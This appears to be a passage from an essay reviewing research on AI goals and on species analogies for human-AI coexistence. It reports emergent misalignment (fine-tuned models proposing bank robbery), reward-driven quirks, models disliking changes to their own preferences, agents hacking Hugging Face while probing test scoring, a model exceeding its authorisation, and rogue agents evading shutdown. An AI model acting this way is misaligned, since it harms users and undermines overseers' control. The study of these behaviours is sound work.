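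In goal misgeneralisation, a system faces situations that differ from those in its training (a distribution shift). It keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

The same thing happened in mazes. A network that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had learned to reach a yellow line. When researchers made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. A third earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but the new mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The network made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

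People had predicted some of this. Langosco and colleagues credit the idea for the cheese maze to a 2020 post by Evan Hubinger and that for the keys and chests to a 2019 post by Matthew Barnett. Both wrote about systems that learn a stand-in for the intended goal, as humans learned to want rich food. Langosco and colleagues expect a stand-in to be easier to learn than the real goal, or to give more frequent feedback. Keys fit this well, because a network finds keys more often than it opens chests. It would have been harder to predict that colour would matter more than shape.

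The CoinRun network might want something, or it might simply be broken. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used a small grid in which they could list every square an agent might be heading for. For each path, they compared the probability that the agent was trying to reach some square with the probability that it was following a fixed rule about which way to move. The probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for an agent that kept going to the goal's old position, and about 7% for one that got stuck when it started from a new square. This method only works where someone can list all the possible goals, which nobody can do for a language model.

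Even in CoinRun, it is hard to say exactly what the network wanted, because its two parts learned different stand-ins for the coin. One part, the actor, chooses moves, and the other, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was next to the final wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the wall. If the actor had been aiming for the position the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall, but it carried on to the right all 114 times.

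More varied training helps a great deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the networks much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network could learn to find coins anywhere in a level if the training coins were spread over the last 20% of the level. In the maze, however, the network kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also came to pursue the coin correctly when it kept learning in the changed levels, without any information about rewards.

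These results support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that rewarding one thing can produce a system that pursues something else. They give less support to the idea that what it pursues will be bizarre. Someone who watched the training levels could have listed "go right", "go to the wall" and "get the coin" as the likely goals. But to fix the problem, the researchers had to know which feature to vary, which is much harder with a system that works on almost everything people do.

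### Bad code and a bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Predictably, the model then wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

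*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The second control matters most because the flawed code was much the same but implied something different about whoever would write it. The result therefore fits the persona account.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then found the effect in many other settings. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

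Reinforcement learning produced this misalignment too, although a score for each answer contains far less information than thousands of written examples of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues infer that general malice is easy to specify in training, perhaps because the network already represents it. Some of their models wrote about having a "bad boy persona" while reasoning. The researchers found a pattern of activity that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

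*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) later tested more directly whether the bad character was there before the fine-tuning. It identified a small group of activity patterns, already present in the model before fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model without fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also made the misalignment worse. This may be because someone who gives bad advice about cars, medicine and law looks more like a bad person than someone who is only wrong about cars. If fine-tuning only taught separate bad habits, we might expect spreading the data to weaken each of them.

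Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the patterns involved in this malice, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same material did. The persona account can explain this, since an answer in the assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence of what the assistant is like than a story about a villain. Still, the result means we can't predict a model's conduct just from how many villains appear in its training text.

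The effect is also easy to overstate. In *Position*, a call for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several ways. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged the answers and what threshold the researchers used. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.52% did. So some of the misalignment in other studies may come from the training data being unusual rather than malicious. We can't simply subtract these figures from the 27.7% above, because the models and judges were different.

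*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ considerably in which kinds had become worse. A forecast that a model will become "misaligned" therefore leaves out much of what we would want to know, including which behaviours will get worse.

Wang and colleagues call emergent misalignment surprising because we would describe the training, for example as "writing insecure code", so differently from the result, for example "being generally evil". But the result is familiar, since bank robbery and world domination are what a person would write if asked to imagine a villain. The change was also easy to undo, at least on these tests, where 200 harmless examples after the insecure code training were enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

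### Forecasts made before training

If these effects follow from the training data, someone who reads the data should be able to predict them. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with over 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a set of training examples and a fault, such as flattery or deception, and asks for the probability that the training will make the fault significantly more common. The researchers trained the models and measured the faults with multiple-choice questions.

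One measure of the forecasts is the AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a random case in which the fault appeared than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Seventeen leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Models asked about the effects of training on themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. This is another reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it will want.

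A forecaster built for the task scored 0.801. It combines four facts:

- how often the fault appeared in other training runs
- how consistently the new examples push a model toward that fault
- how broadly they push it toward bad behaviour of any kind
- how often the model already showed the fault before training

Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the fault appeared and 0 if it didn't:

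Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

Lower scores are better. The fault appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so someone who always answered 22% would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The special forecaster scored 0.134, a modest improvement.

The forecaster had to generalise, because it learned from the twelve weaker models and the researchers tested it on the five strongest and on new sets of examples. So experience with weaker models helped to predict what training would do to stronger ones, at least across a fairly small difference in ability. But the training runs were small, with 1,000 examples each and no reinforcement learning, and choosing a bad answer from a list isn't the same as behaving badly. The researchers also had to tell the forecaster which fault to look for. Chen and colleagues suggest extending the method to faults that nobody has named, which is closer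 to what we would need for a new kind of mind.

### Owls and goblins

A model can acquire a trait that nobody could detect by reading its training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model on what was left. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

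The preference did not pass from teacher to student when the two were built on different base models. An invented network with two adjustable numbers, p and q, shows why this might be. Its tendency to say "owl" is p + q, and its tendency to continue a list with a 7 is p. Suppose a teacher starts as this network, and training it to say "owl" more often raises both p and q by 1. It then also writes more 7s. A student that starts from the same original network and learns to match the teacher's 7s has to raise its own p by 1, which also raises its tendency to say "owl", by half as much as the teacher's rose. In a different network, the number that controls 7s might not affect the tendency to say "owl", so copying the 7s would not change it. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for students that start from the same parameters as their teacher.

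*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports further limits. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. How well a preference passed on depended heavily on the size of this addition, called its rank. A liking for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a liking for owls at rank 64, while a liking for dolphins didn't pass on at all. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. They never saw it in Meta's Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

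The surrounding text mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues trained one student model with an opening line that said it was ChatGPT. When the test used the same line, the student mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in up to 97.9% of its answers. When the line said it was Qwen, which it was, the student mentioned wolves in 0.9%. We would hardly say a person loved wolves if her love depended on which name we called her. The student had picked up something closer to a habit triggered by certain words than to a lasting want.

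In the subliminal learning experiment, the student's new preference was not visible in the numbers, but anyone who had tested the teacher could have guessed it. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so AI systems do have something like ancestry, and we may sometimes predict a model's preferences better from that ancestry than from reading its training data.

OpenAI was similarly surprised when its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later traced the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy, which was meant to be playful. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses.

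OpenAI meant to reward a nerdy style, but the scoring system it used tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or other creatures. This happened in 76.2% of the sets of tasks that staff checked. As creatures became more common in answers written under the Nerdy instructions, they also became more common in answers written without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks that later training on the models' own answers may have reinforced this habit. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit even though it never had the personality. The habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

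The models' fondness for the word "goblin" is hardly a goal, but it developed much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. It grew from something that accompanied what the developers meant to reward. It also supports the persona account, because a nerdy human might well joke about goblins. Someone could have predicted that the models would become more whimsical, but probably not that they would mention pigeons.

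### Preferences on a questionnaire

Another way to find out what a model wants is to have it make thousands of choices. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these events. If models only repeat disconnected opinions from their training text, their choices should often contradict each other.

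The simplest contradiction is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets.

The researchers then gave each event an average value μ and a spread σ, so that the probability of choosing x over y is:

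P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average value of 1, y has 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Values of this kind fit larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

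The models had some preferences that no developer would want. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. They also disliked outcomes in which their own preferences were reversed, as Bostrom would predict. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their preferences.

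The figure for lives is less solid than it sounds, because nobody got it by offering the model ten lives for one. The researchers fitted a curve to the model's choices about different numbers of lives, N:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Here a measures how much the model's choices depend on the number of lives, and b how much they favour the country. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. If the difference in b is 0.5 and a is 1, the rate is about 1.6 lives to one. If a is 0.2, so that the difference between ten lives and twenty hardly affects the model's choices, the same small difference in b gives a rate of about 12 to one. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that a model's choices strongly favour one country, or that they depend little on the number of lives.

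The order of the options also affects answers, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the results. This is sensible, but a model that always picked the first option would then look perfectly indifferent, when it might have no preference to measure. "Randomness, Not Representation", a 2025 paper by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that models' apparent cultural values also changed considerably with the format of the questions.

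These findings are compatible because a model's average over many answers can be steady while single answers vary, just as a town's opinion polls can be steady although its residents disagree. Averages are useful for predicting what a model will do across a million conversations, but less so for predicting what one agent will do in one long task, where it acts on whatever it happens to conclude.

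Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have more similar values, which they attribute to overlapping training text. If they are right, the next model's answers should be fairly easy to predict from those of existing models, even when those answers are unwelcome.

AI systems show patterns in free conversation that a questionnaire would miss. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, their conversations tended to drift from philosophy to gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in symbols or near silence. In the model's system card, a report published with it in 2025, Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model for it on purpose.

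One interpretation is that Claude wants spiritual experience. Another is that it tends to reply slightly more warmly than the message it received. If each reply were 10% warmer than the message before it, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as warm as the first message, though nobody would notice the tendency in a single reply. To show that Claude has spiritual experience as a goal, experimenters would have to find it steering toward that goal despite obstacles, for instance by bringing an unrelated conversation back to it after an interruption. The themes themselves, such as gratitude and cosmic unity, are common in human writing.

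### Errors that serve no goal

An AI system might have no stable goal when it misbehaves. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which predicts that more intelligent things will behave less coherently. As evidence, he asked some people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey only recorded opinions, but the theory gave later researchers a prediction to test.

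Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, tested it by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the average error over many attempts, variance is how much the attempts differ, and incoherence is the share of the total error (bias² plus variance) that comes from variance. Suppose two kitchen scales each weigh a 100-gram weight many times. The first reads 103 every time, so its bias² is 9, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. The second reads 97 half the time and 103 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1. A model pursuing the wrong goal should err like the first scale, and a model with no consistent goal should err like the second.

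The researchers gave several models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Even on a single question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its answer changed almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to survive, at least in that model.

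The prediction about intelligence had weaker support. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, for a reason the researchers partly acknowledge. Nearly all their tasks had a right answer, and they believe the training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, as with the reward that led to ChatGPT's goblins, and the researchers worry that the resulting error will remain while other errors shrink. Suppose a badly chosen reward adds 4 to a model's error and variance adds 16. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance,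 is then 16/20, or 80%. If a more capable model has a variance of only 1 and the 4 stays the same, incoherence falls to 1/5, or 20%, and most of the remaining error comes from consistently pursuing the wrong thing.

A system can also act inconsistently while pursuing a goal, as a burglar does when he tries a different window every night. The programming tests avoid some of this problem because they measure results instead of methods. For the open-ended safety questions, however, the researchers measured how much the answers varied, so they could not say how far any answer was from a particular goal.

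### From these systems to more capable ones

Most of these experiments used small tasks or short conversations, but in 2026 there was also evidence from agents working over longer periods. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test was scored. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

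We might expect an interest in scoring from systems that developers have trained on many scored tasks, just as CoinRun's networks went for the place where the coin had always been. Such an interest is neither alien nor especially human. But this behaviour fits more than one goal. An agent might want a high score for its own sake, or it might want to complete the task and treat the scoring as a clue to what the task requires. Agents with these two goals would behave differently if learning about the scoring could no longer help with the task.

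Today's language models seem to want mostly human things. The villains they imitate are stock villains, their expressions of bliss resemble human spiritual writing, and their talk of goblins comes from human jokes. This favours the view of Marks and colleagues over the expectation that AI systems would want things nobody could recognise, although the persona account has explained these results better than it predicted them. The evidence also favours Yudkowsky and Soares's view that rewards do not reliably produce the intended result, because small, apparently harmless training choices repeatedly changed behaviour in areas far from those the developers were watching.

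None of the experiments gave a system the kind of new options that contraception gave humans. The CoinRun networks could only move around a level, and the models that answered questions about ruling the world had no opportunity to do so. The evidence on what greater ability will bring is also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that stated preferences became more orderly in larger models, while Hägele and colleagues found that errors on hard tasks did not. Both trends could continue, which would make systems' opinions easy to predict but leave their worst mistakes hard to predict.

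Greater use of reinforcement learning could still make future systems less human-like than today's. The networks in this section with the least human goals, those that went for the right-hand wall or for useless keys, learned only from rewards, while those with the most human faults were first trained on human writing. Researchers could test whether the rewards make the difference by repeating the bad-advice experiments on models that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they have had. Before each experiment, they could record whether they expect the model to act like a human villain or in a way that no familiar term describes.

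## What the coexistence of species can and cannot teach

No experiment has given an AI system great power over people. Humans already have such power over other animals, so several writers have used the history of species to forecast how we would fare under AI. They disagree about which animal we would resemble.

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in a newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought people would probably be better off that way, since we treat our domestic animals kindly on the whole. In his 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*, however, an imaginary author calls the same prospect "so dishonourable a future".

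In 2019 Stuart Russell compared humans to gorillas and used the name "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once much more intelligent machines exist. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed in 2025 that we aim to be like babies, with AI as our mother.

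Others think a partnership is possible. The biologist William Haseltine (2026) argues in *A New Form Of Life* that AI is already alive, because AI systems reproduce, vary, undergo selection and use energy. But he leaves open how we will get on with it, writing that possible outcomes "range from extinction to partnership" (quoted in Huffman, 2026, *What Will Be the Ultimate Relationship Between AI and Humans?*). The biologists Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey suggested in 2025 that humans and AI might even merge into a single evolving individual.

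### How other species have fared under humans

Each of these writers can find real examples, because human power has affected other species in very different ways.

| Animal | Recent situation | What people have mostly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-eating mammals weighing over a tonne | 46 of 57 species have died out in the last 50,000 years | Meat |
| Western lowland gorillas | About 360,000 in 2013, falling by 2.7% a year | Their forest, and meat |
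| Chickens | About 27 billion alive, and over 75 billion killed each year | Meat and eggs |
| Dogs | 700 million to a billion, most of them roaming freely | Company and work |
| Giant pandas | About 1,900 in the wild, and rising | The pandas themselves |
| Honeybees | About 100 million managed hives | Honey and pollination |

The count of extinct species comes from a 2024 review by Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues, who mainly blame human hunting, though other researchers think the changing climate contributed more. The figures for chickens and hives come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and the panda figure comes from the Chinese government.

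The total weight of the world's mammals gives a rough idea of how other species have fared alongside people. In 2025 Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated that people and their domesticated mammals together weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. In 1850 they weighed about 200 million, roughly the same as all wild mammals, whose total weight has since fallen by more than half. The group's more detailed estimate, from 2023, gave 630 million tonnes (58%) for domesticated mammals, mostly cattle, 390 million (36%) for people, and 60 million (6%) for wild mammals, with 40 million of that in the sea and 20 million on land.

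Chickens are more successful than almost any other bird in terms of numbers, but few people would want to live like one. So a forecast that humans will survive alongside AI leaves out much of what we would want to know, including what our lives would be like.

The table also has a serious limitation as a reference class, because humans are the stronger party in every row. Pandas are not much cleverer than cattle, but their lives are very different because of human tastes and needs. We can therefore use these cases to predict how a mind like ours would treat weaker creatures, but we don't know whether an AI's mind will be like ours.

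Still, some of the comparisons depend on facts we could establish without knowing what an AI wants:

| Comparison | What has to be true of AI and humans | Could we know this without knowing what the AI wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | AI is far more capable and competes with us for resources | The difference in capability, yes. The competition, only partly |
| Horses and dogs | AI needs something from us | Largely, by checking who supplies and repairs it |
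| Partners in a symbiosis | Each needs the other | Largely, in the same way |
| Mother and baby | AI cares about us | No, because caring is a want |
| Pandas | AI wants to preserve us | No, for the same reason |

### A gap in capability

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page by Katja Grace and others, sets out the reasoning behind the gorilla comparison. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it because they are more cognitively capable. The conclusion is that if AI becomes more capable than humans, people will no longer decide what happens, and the future will be worth far less than it could have been.

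One of several objections on the same page is that intelligence doesn't generally bring power over other animals, since elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious way. This objection is weaker than it looks, because elephants and moths want very little that the other has. A more serious problem for the argument is that a species can also become dangerous to others in ways that don't depend on greater intelligence. The brown tree snake needed no great intelligence to wipe out most of Guam's native forest birds after it reached the island in the 1940s.

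It's also unclear which abilities matter. A calculator does sums better than any person but has no power over anyone. Ngo avoids this problem by talking about the abilities we use to keep control, which presumably include planning, persuasion and inventing technology. Testers can measure many of these in an AI without knowing what it wants.

Another objection is that humans owe their power largely to culture, not individual cleverness. One person alone in a forest is no great threat to a gorilla, but people together can draw on language, tools and knowledge built up over thousands of generations. The objection is probably right, but it gives us little reason to worry less about AI. Language models have absorbed much of that culture from our writing, and a company can give what one model has learned to a million copies at once.

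The argument has a gap between its last two steps. A more capable AI might take control of the future, but whether the future then loses its value depends on what the AI does with that control. Gorillas lost control of their future to humans long ago. Since the late 1980s, the number of mountain gorillas has risen from about 600 to over 1,000 because some people decided to protect them, while western lowland gorillas have declined. The same capability gap put people in control in both cases, but what they did with that control depended on other facts about them.

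Perhaps the most obvious objection is that gorillas did not design humans. Carlsmith, who calls the second species argument "very far from airtight", makes the same point about a comparison between advanced AI and aliens on their way to Earth: "we get to build the aliens in question". If gorillas had been able to choose which early humans bred, test them for decades and shut away the dangerous ones, gorillas might be better off today. We can take only limited comfort from this, because developers have repeatedly trained systems with wants they did not intend. But developers have also noticed and corrected some of those wants.

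We may not be able to turn off an AI just because we built it. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees hadn't flicked humanity's off switch, and held his throat to show where it was. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this better. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, explains that to shut down a rogue AI agent, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it runs on and be able to force that hardware off. The agent might be running on hijacked computers in several countries, or on a server that someone rented anonymously.

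### Competing for the same things

Hunters kill gorillas for meat, but people also harm them without meaning to, by clearing their forests for farms. Ecologists have a well-developed theory of what happens when two species need the same things.

In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in glass tubes. Each did well alone, but when they shared one food supply, one species always eliminated the other. This became known as competitive exclusion, the principle that two species limited by exactly the same resource cannot both last. Gause also found a pair that could live together, because one fed mostly on bacteria floating in the water and the other on yeast at the bottom.

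The ecologist Peter Chesson later worked out how different two species have to be. They can coexist if:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the two species' competitive abilities. The niche overlap, ρ, is 0 if the species don't affect each other and 1 if they hold each other back as much as they hold back their own kind. If ρ is 0.6, the ratio of their abilities has to be between 0.6 and 1.67 for the species to coexist.

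Suppose an island can feed 1,000 finches or 1,000 sparrows if either live there alone. Each sparrow holds back the finches as much as half a finch would, and each finch holds back the sparrows as much as 0.72 of a sparrow would. Then:

ρ = √(0.5 × 0.72) = 0.6

κ(finches) / κ(sparrows) = √(0.72 / 0.5) = 1.2

This ratio is within the range, and the island's populations settle at about 780 finches and 440 sparrows. If we change the two effects to 0.3 and 1.2, the overlap is still 0.6 but the ratio rises to 2, and the sparrows die out.

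With effects of 0.375 and 0.96, the ratio is 1.6, just inside the range. Both species survive, with about 980 finches and 60 sparrows. An ecologist would call this coexistence, although the sparrow population is 94% smaller than it would be without the finches.

The condition also implies that the larger the gap in ability, the less two species can overlap and still coexist. If one species were a hundred times better at competing, the overlap would have to be below 0.01. If something similar were true of AI, we could live safely beside a vastly more capable system only if it needed almost nothing that we need.

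We can't apply the formula to AI, however. The sparrows survive because, when they become rare, each pair has fewer other sparrows to compete with and raises more young, so the population recovers. An AI system doesn't breed, and its numbers needn't depend on crowding. A company, or the AI itself, decides how many copies to run. Humans do breed, but a hundred survivors with plenty of food would be unlikely to recover if the AI didn't want them to.

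The theory also treats overlap and ability as fixed for long periods, but an agent that plans can change both. People had little conflict with whales until they found that whale oil burned well in lamps. An AI might invent a power source that makes our farmland useless to it, or discover a use for something we can't do without.

An agent that plans can also act in ways that have little to do with competition. People deliberately exterminated the smallpox virus, and they set aside forests for pandas, which could never have held that land against farmers. Both decisions came from what people wanted. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses ecology more cautiously. It derives three risk indicators from ecological models to help people assess AI, which requires much less of the theory than predicting who will survive.

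Access to resources in space might not stop a powerful AI from competing with us, though some people hope it would. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. The boy-bird in Yudkowsky and Soares's fable used the same reasoning about nest stones, and the answer he got applies here too. Even a tiny loss is a reason not to spare us, so the AI would have to care about us at least slightly to accept it. It would also begin on Earth, where the power stations and chip factories are, and might well take the nearest resources first.

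Even when resources are plentiful, two parties can compete for something that only one of them can have. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gives the example of two species that both want to be dominant, and thinks merging with AI is probably our best case. How much an AI will compete with us therefore depends partly on how much electricity and material it needs, which we can estimate, and partly on what it wants to do with them.

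### Dependence

Butler thought machines would treat us well because they would depend on us, as we depend on animals. This is a better argument for expecting kindness from machines than the good treatment of horses.

The later history of the horse is a problem for this argument, because people's dependence on horses protected the animals only while there was no substitute. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers stopped breeding horses because tractors and lorries could do the work. Horses hadn't become weaker or less willing, and nobody had turned against them.

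Dependence doesn't guarantee good treatment, even while it lasts. We depend on chickens for food and treat many of them badly. An AI that needed human technicians would have a reason to keep some of them alive and working, but it could do that without wanting people in general to flourish.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model Butler's argument mathematically. They assume nothing about what AI systems want and ask which kinds of AI would become common. In their model, AI systems belong to lineages whose members share parameters and equipment, so a single failure can hit a whole lineage. An AI can use all its resources to copy itself, or use some to help people and spread more slowly. People can restore systems after a failure, and may favour those that helped them.

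To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose four years out of five are normal, and in the fifth a shared fault brings the systems down. People then restore all of the helpful systems but only a tenth of the rest.

| How often a lineage helps people | Each normal year | The bad year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | × 2 | × 0.1 | × 1.6 |
| Always | × 1.2 | × 1 | × 2.1 |
| Half the time | × 1.6 | × 0.55 | × 3.6 |

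Helping works like insurance. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal years but loses nearly everything in the bad year, so the lineage that helps half the time overtakes it. If people instead restored 55% of every lineage regardless of how it behaved, the lineage that never helps would grow by a factor of 8.8 and the others would fall behind. If that lineage could restore itself completely, it would grow by a factor of 16.

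So dependence alone isn't enough. People also have to reward the right systems, and Lo and Zhao find several ways this can break down. AI lineages may get better at restoring themselves. AI systems may become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and they benefit even if they leave it to others.

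Natural selection may also favour some helpfulness but too little for humans to survive, just as the sparrows could coexist with finches and still almost disappear. The result is more hopeful for AI that cannot restore itself at all. If humans decline, this AI loses its repairers and declines too, so under the model's assumptions it never drives the human population to zero.

These results come from a model with very simple assumptions about how AI affects human numbers. AI systems that plan could behave quite differently from lineages under blind selection. A planner that expected to need human help for only five more years might stop being helpful after that. But the model does give people something they could monitor without knowing what an AI thinks or wants, which is how much of the work of running, repairing and supplying AI systems still needs humans.

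### Partners and parts

Biologists call a relationship in which both species benefit a mutualism. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes "conditional mutualism" to replace the idea that AI should simply obey. People would rely on AI for things like memory and prediction, while AI would rely on people and their institutions for data and energy. The mutualism is conditional because either side can start to take more than it gives, so the proposal includes rules and institutions to keep the exchange fair.

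*Eigenism* (2026) uses coral as a model for partnership between humans and AI. A coral shelters algae in its tissue, and the algae supply it with energy from sunlight. The paper describes a hope that AI systems will form deep bonds with particular people, which would keep the partnership going once AI is more capable. Those people would carry part of each system's identity and be irreplaceable to it, so different AI factions would defend humanity to defend themselves. An AI would also have a reason to respect weaker minds, because newer models will eventually overtake it.

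Coral is a less reassuring example than it seems, because its partnership with algae, though hundreds of millions of years old, still depends on conditions staying within a narrow range. When the sea gets a few degrees too warm for several weeks, corals lose their algae, turn white and often starve. The proposal in *Eigenism* also relies on an AI wanting its identity to continue and being unable to store that identity more safely in a file than in a person. We can't assume either if we don't know what the AI wants.

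Partner species can even merge into one organism. Most types of cell in our bodies contain mitochondria, which release energy from food and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Hochberg and Rainey use this merger to illustrate how humans might become parts of an entity that AI coordinates, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of their article. They think it's hard to predict whether such a change would be good for us, and want people to study past mergers so that we can steer this one.

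Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already worked out that, for a person and an AI to merge, the ways they affect each other's reproduction would have to pass to the next generation together. Human children already resemble their parents, so it would be enough to copy the algorithms from the parents' AI devices to the child's. That is technically easy, and no law of biology prevents it.

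In September 2026 a working group discussed mergers of this kind as an alternative to seeing AI as either a master or a tool. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, James Evans, one of the organisers, called this a promising way of thinking. Google paid for part of the meeting and employs two of the four organisers.

Mitochondria have lasted, and they vastly outnumber people. But human mitochondria keep only 37 of the thousand or more genes their free-living ancestors probably had, and they can't live on their own. Someone who hopes to remain a person with her own plans might not consider a similar future a success.

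### Care that somebody has to build

Hinton's comparison to a mother and her baby differs in that it doesn't depend on our being useful. A baby does nothing for its mother in exchange for her care. According to Dupré's *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Hinton told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that smart AI agents would quickly seek to stay alive and gain control, so trying to dominate them would fail. He called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

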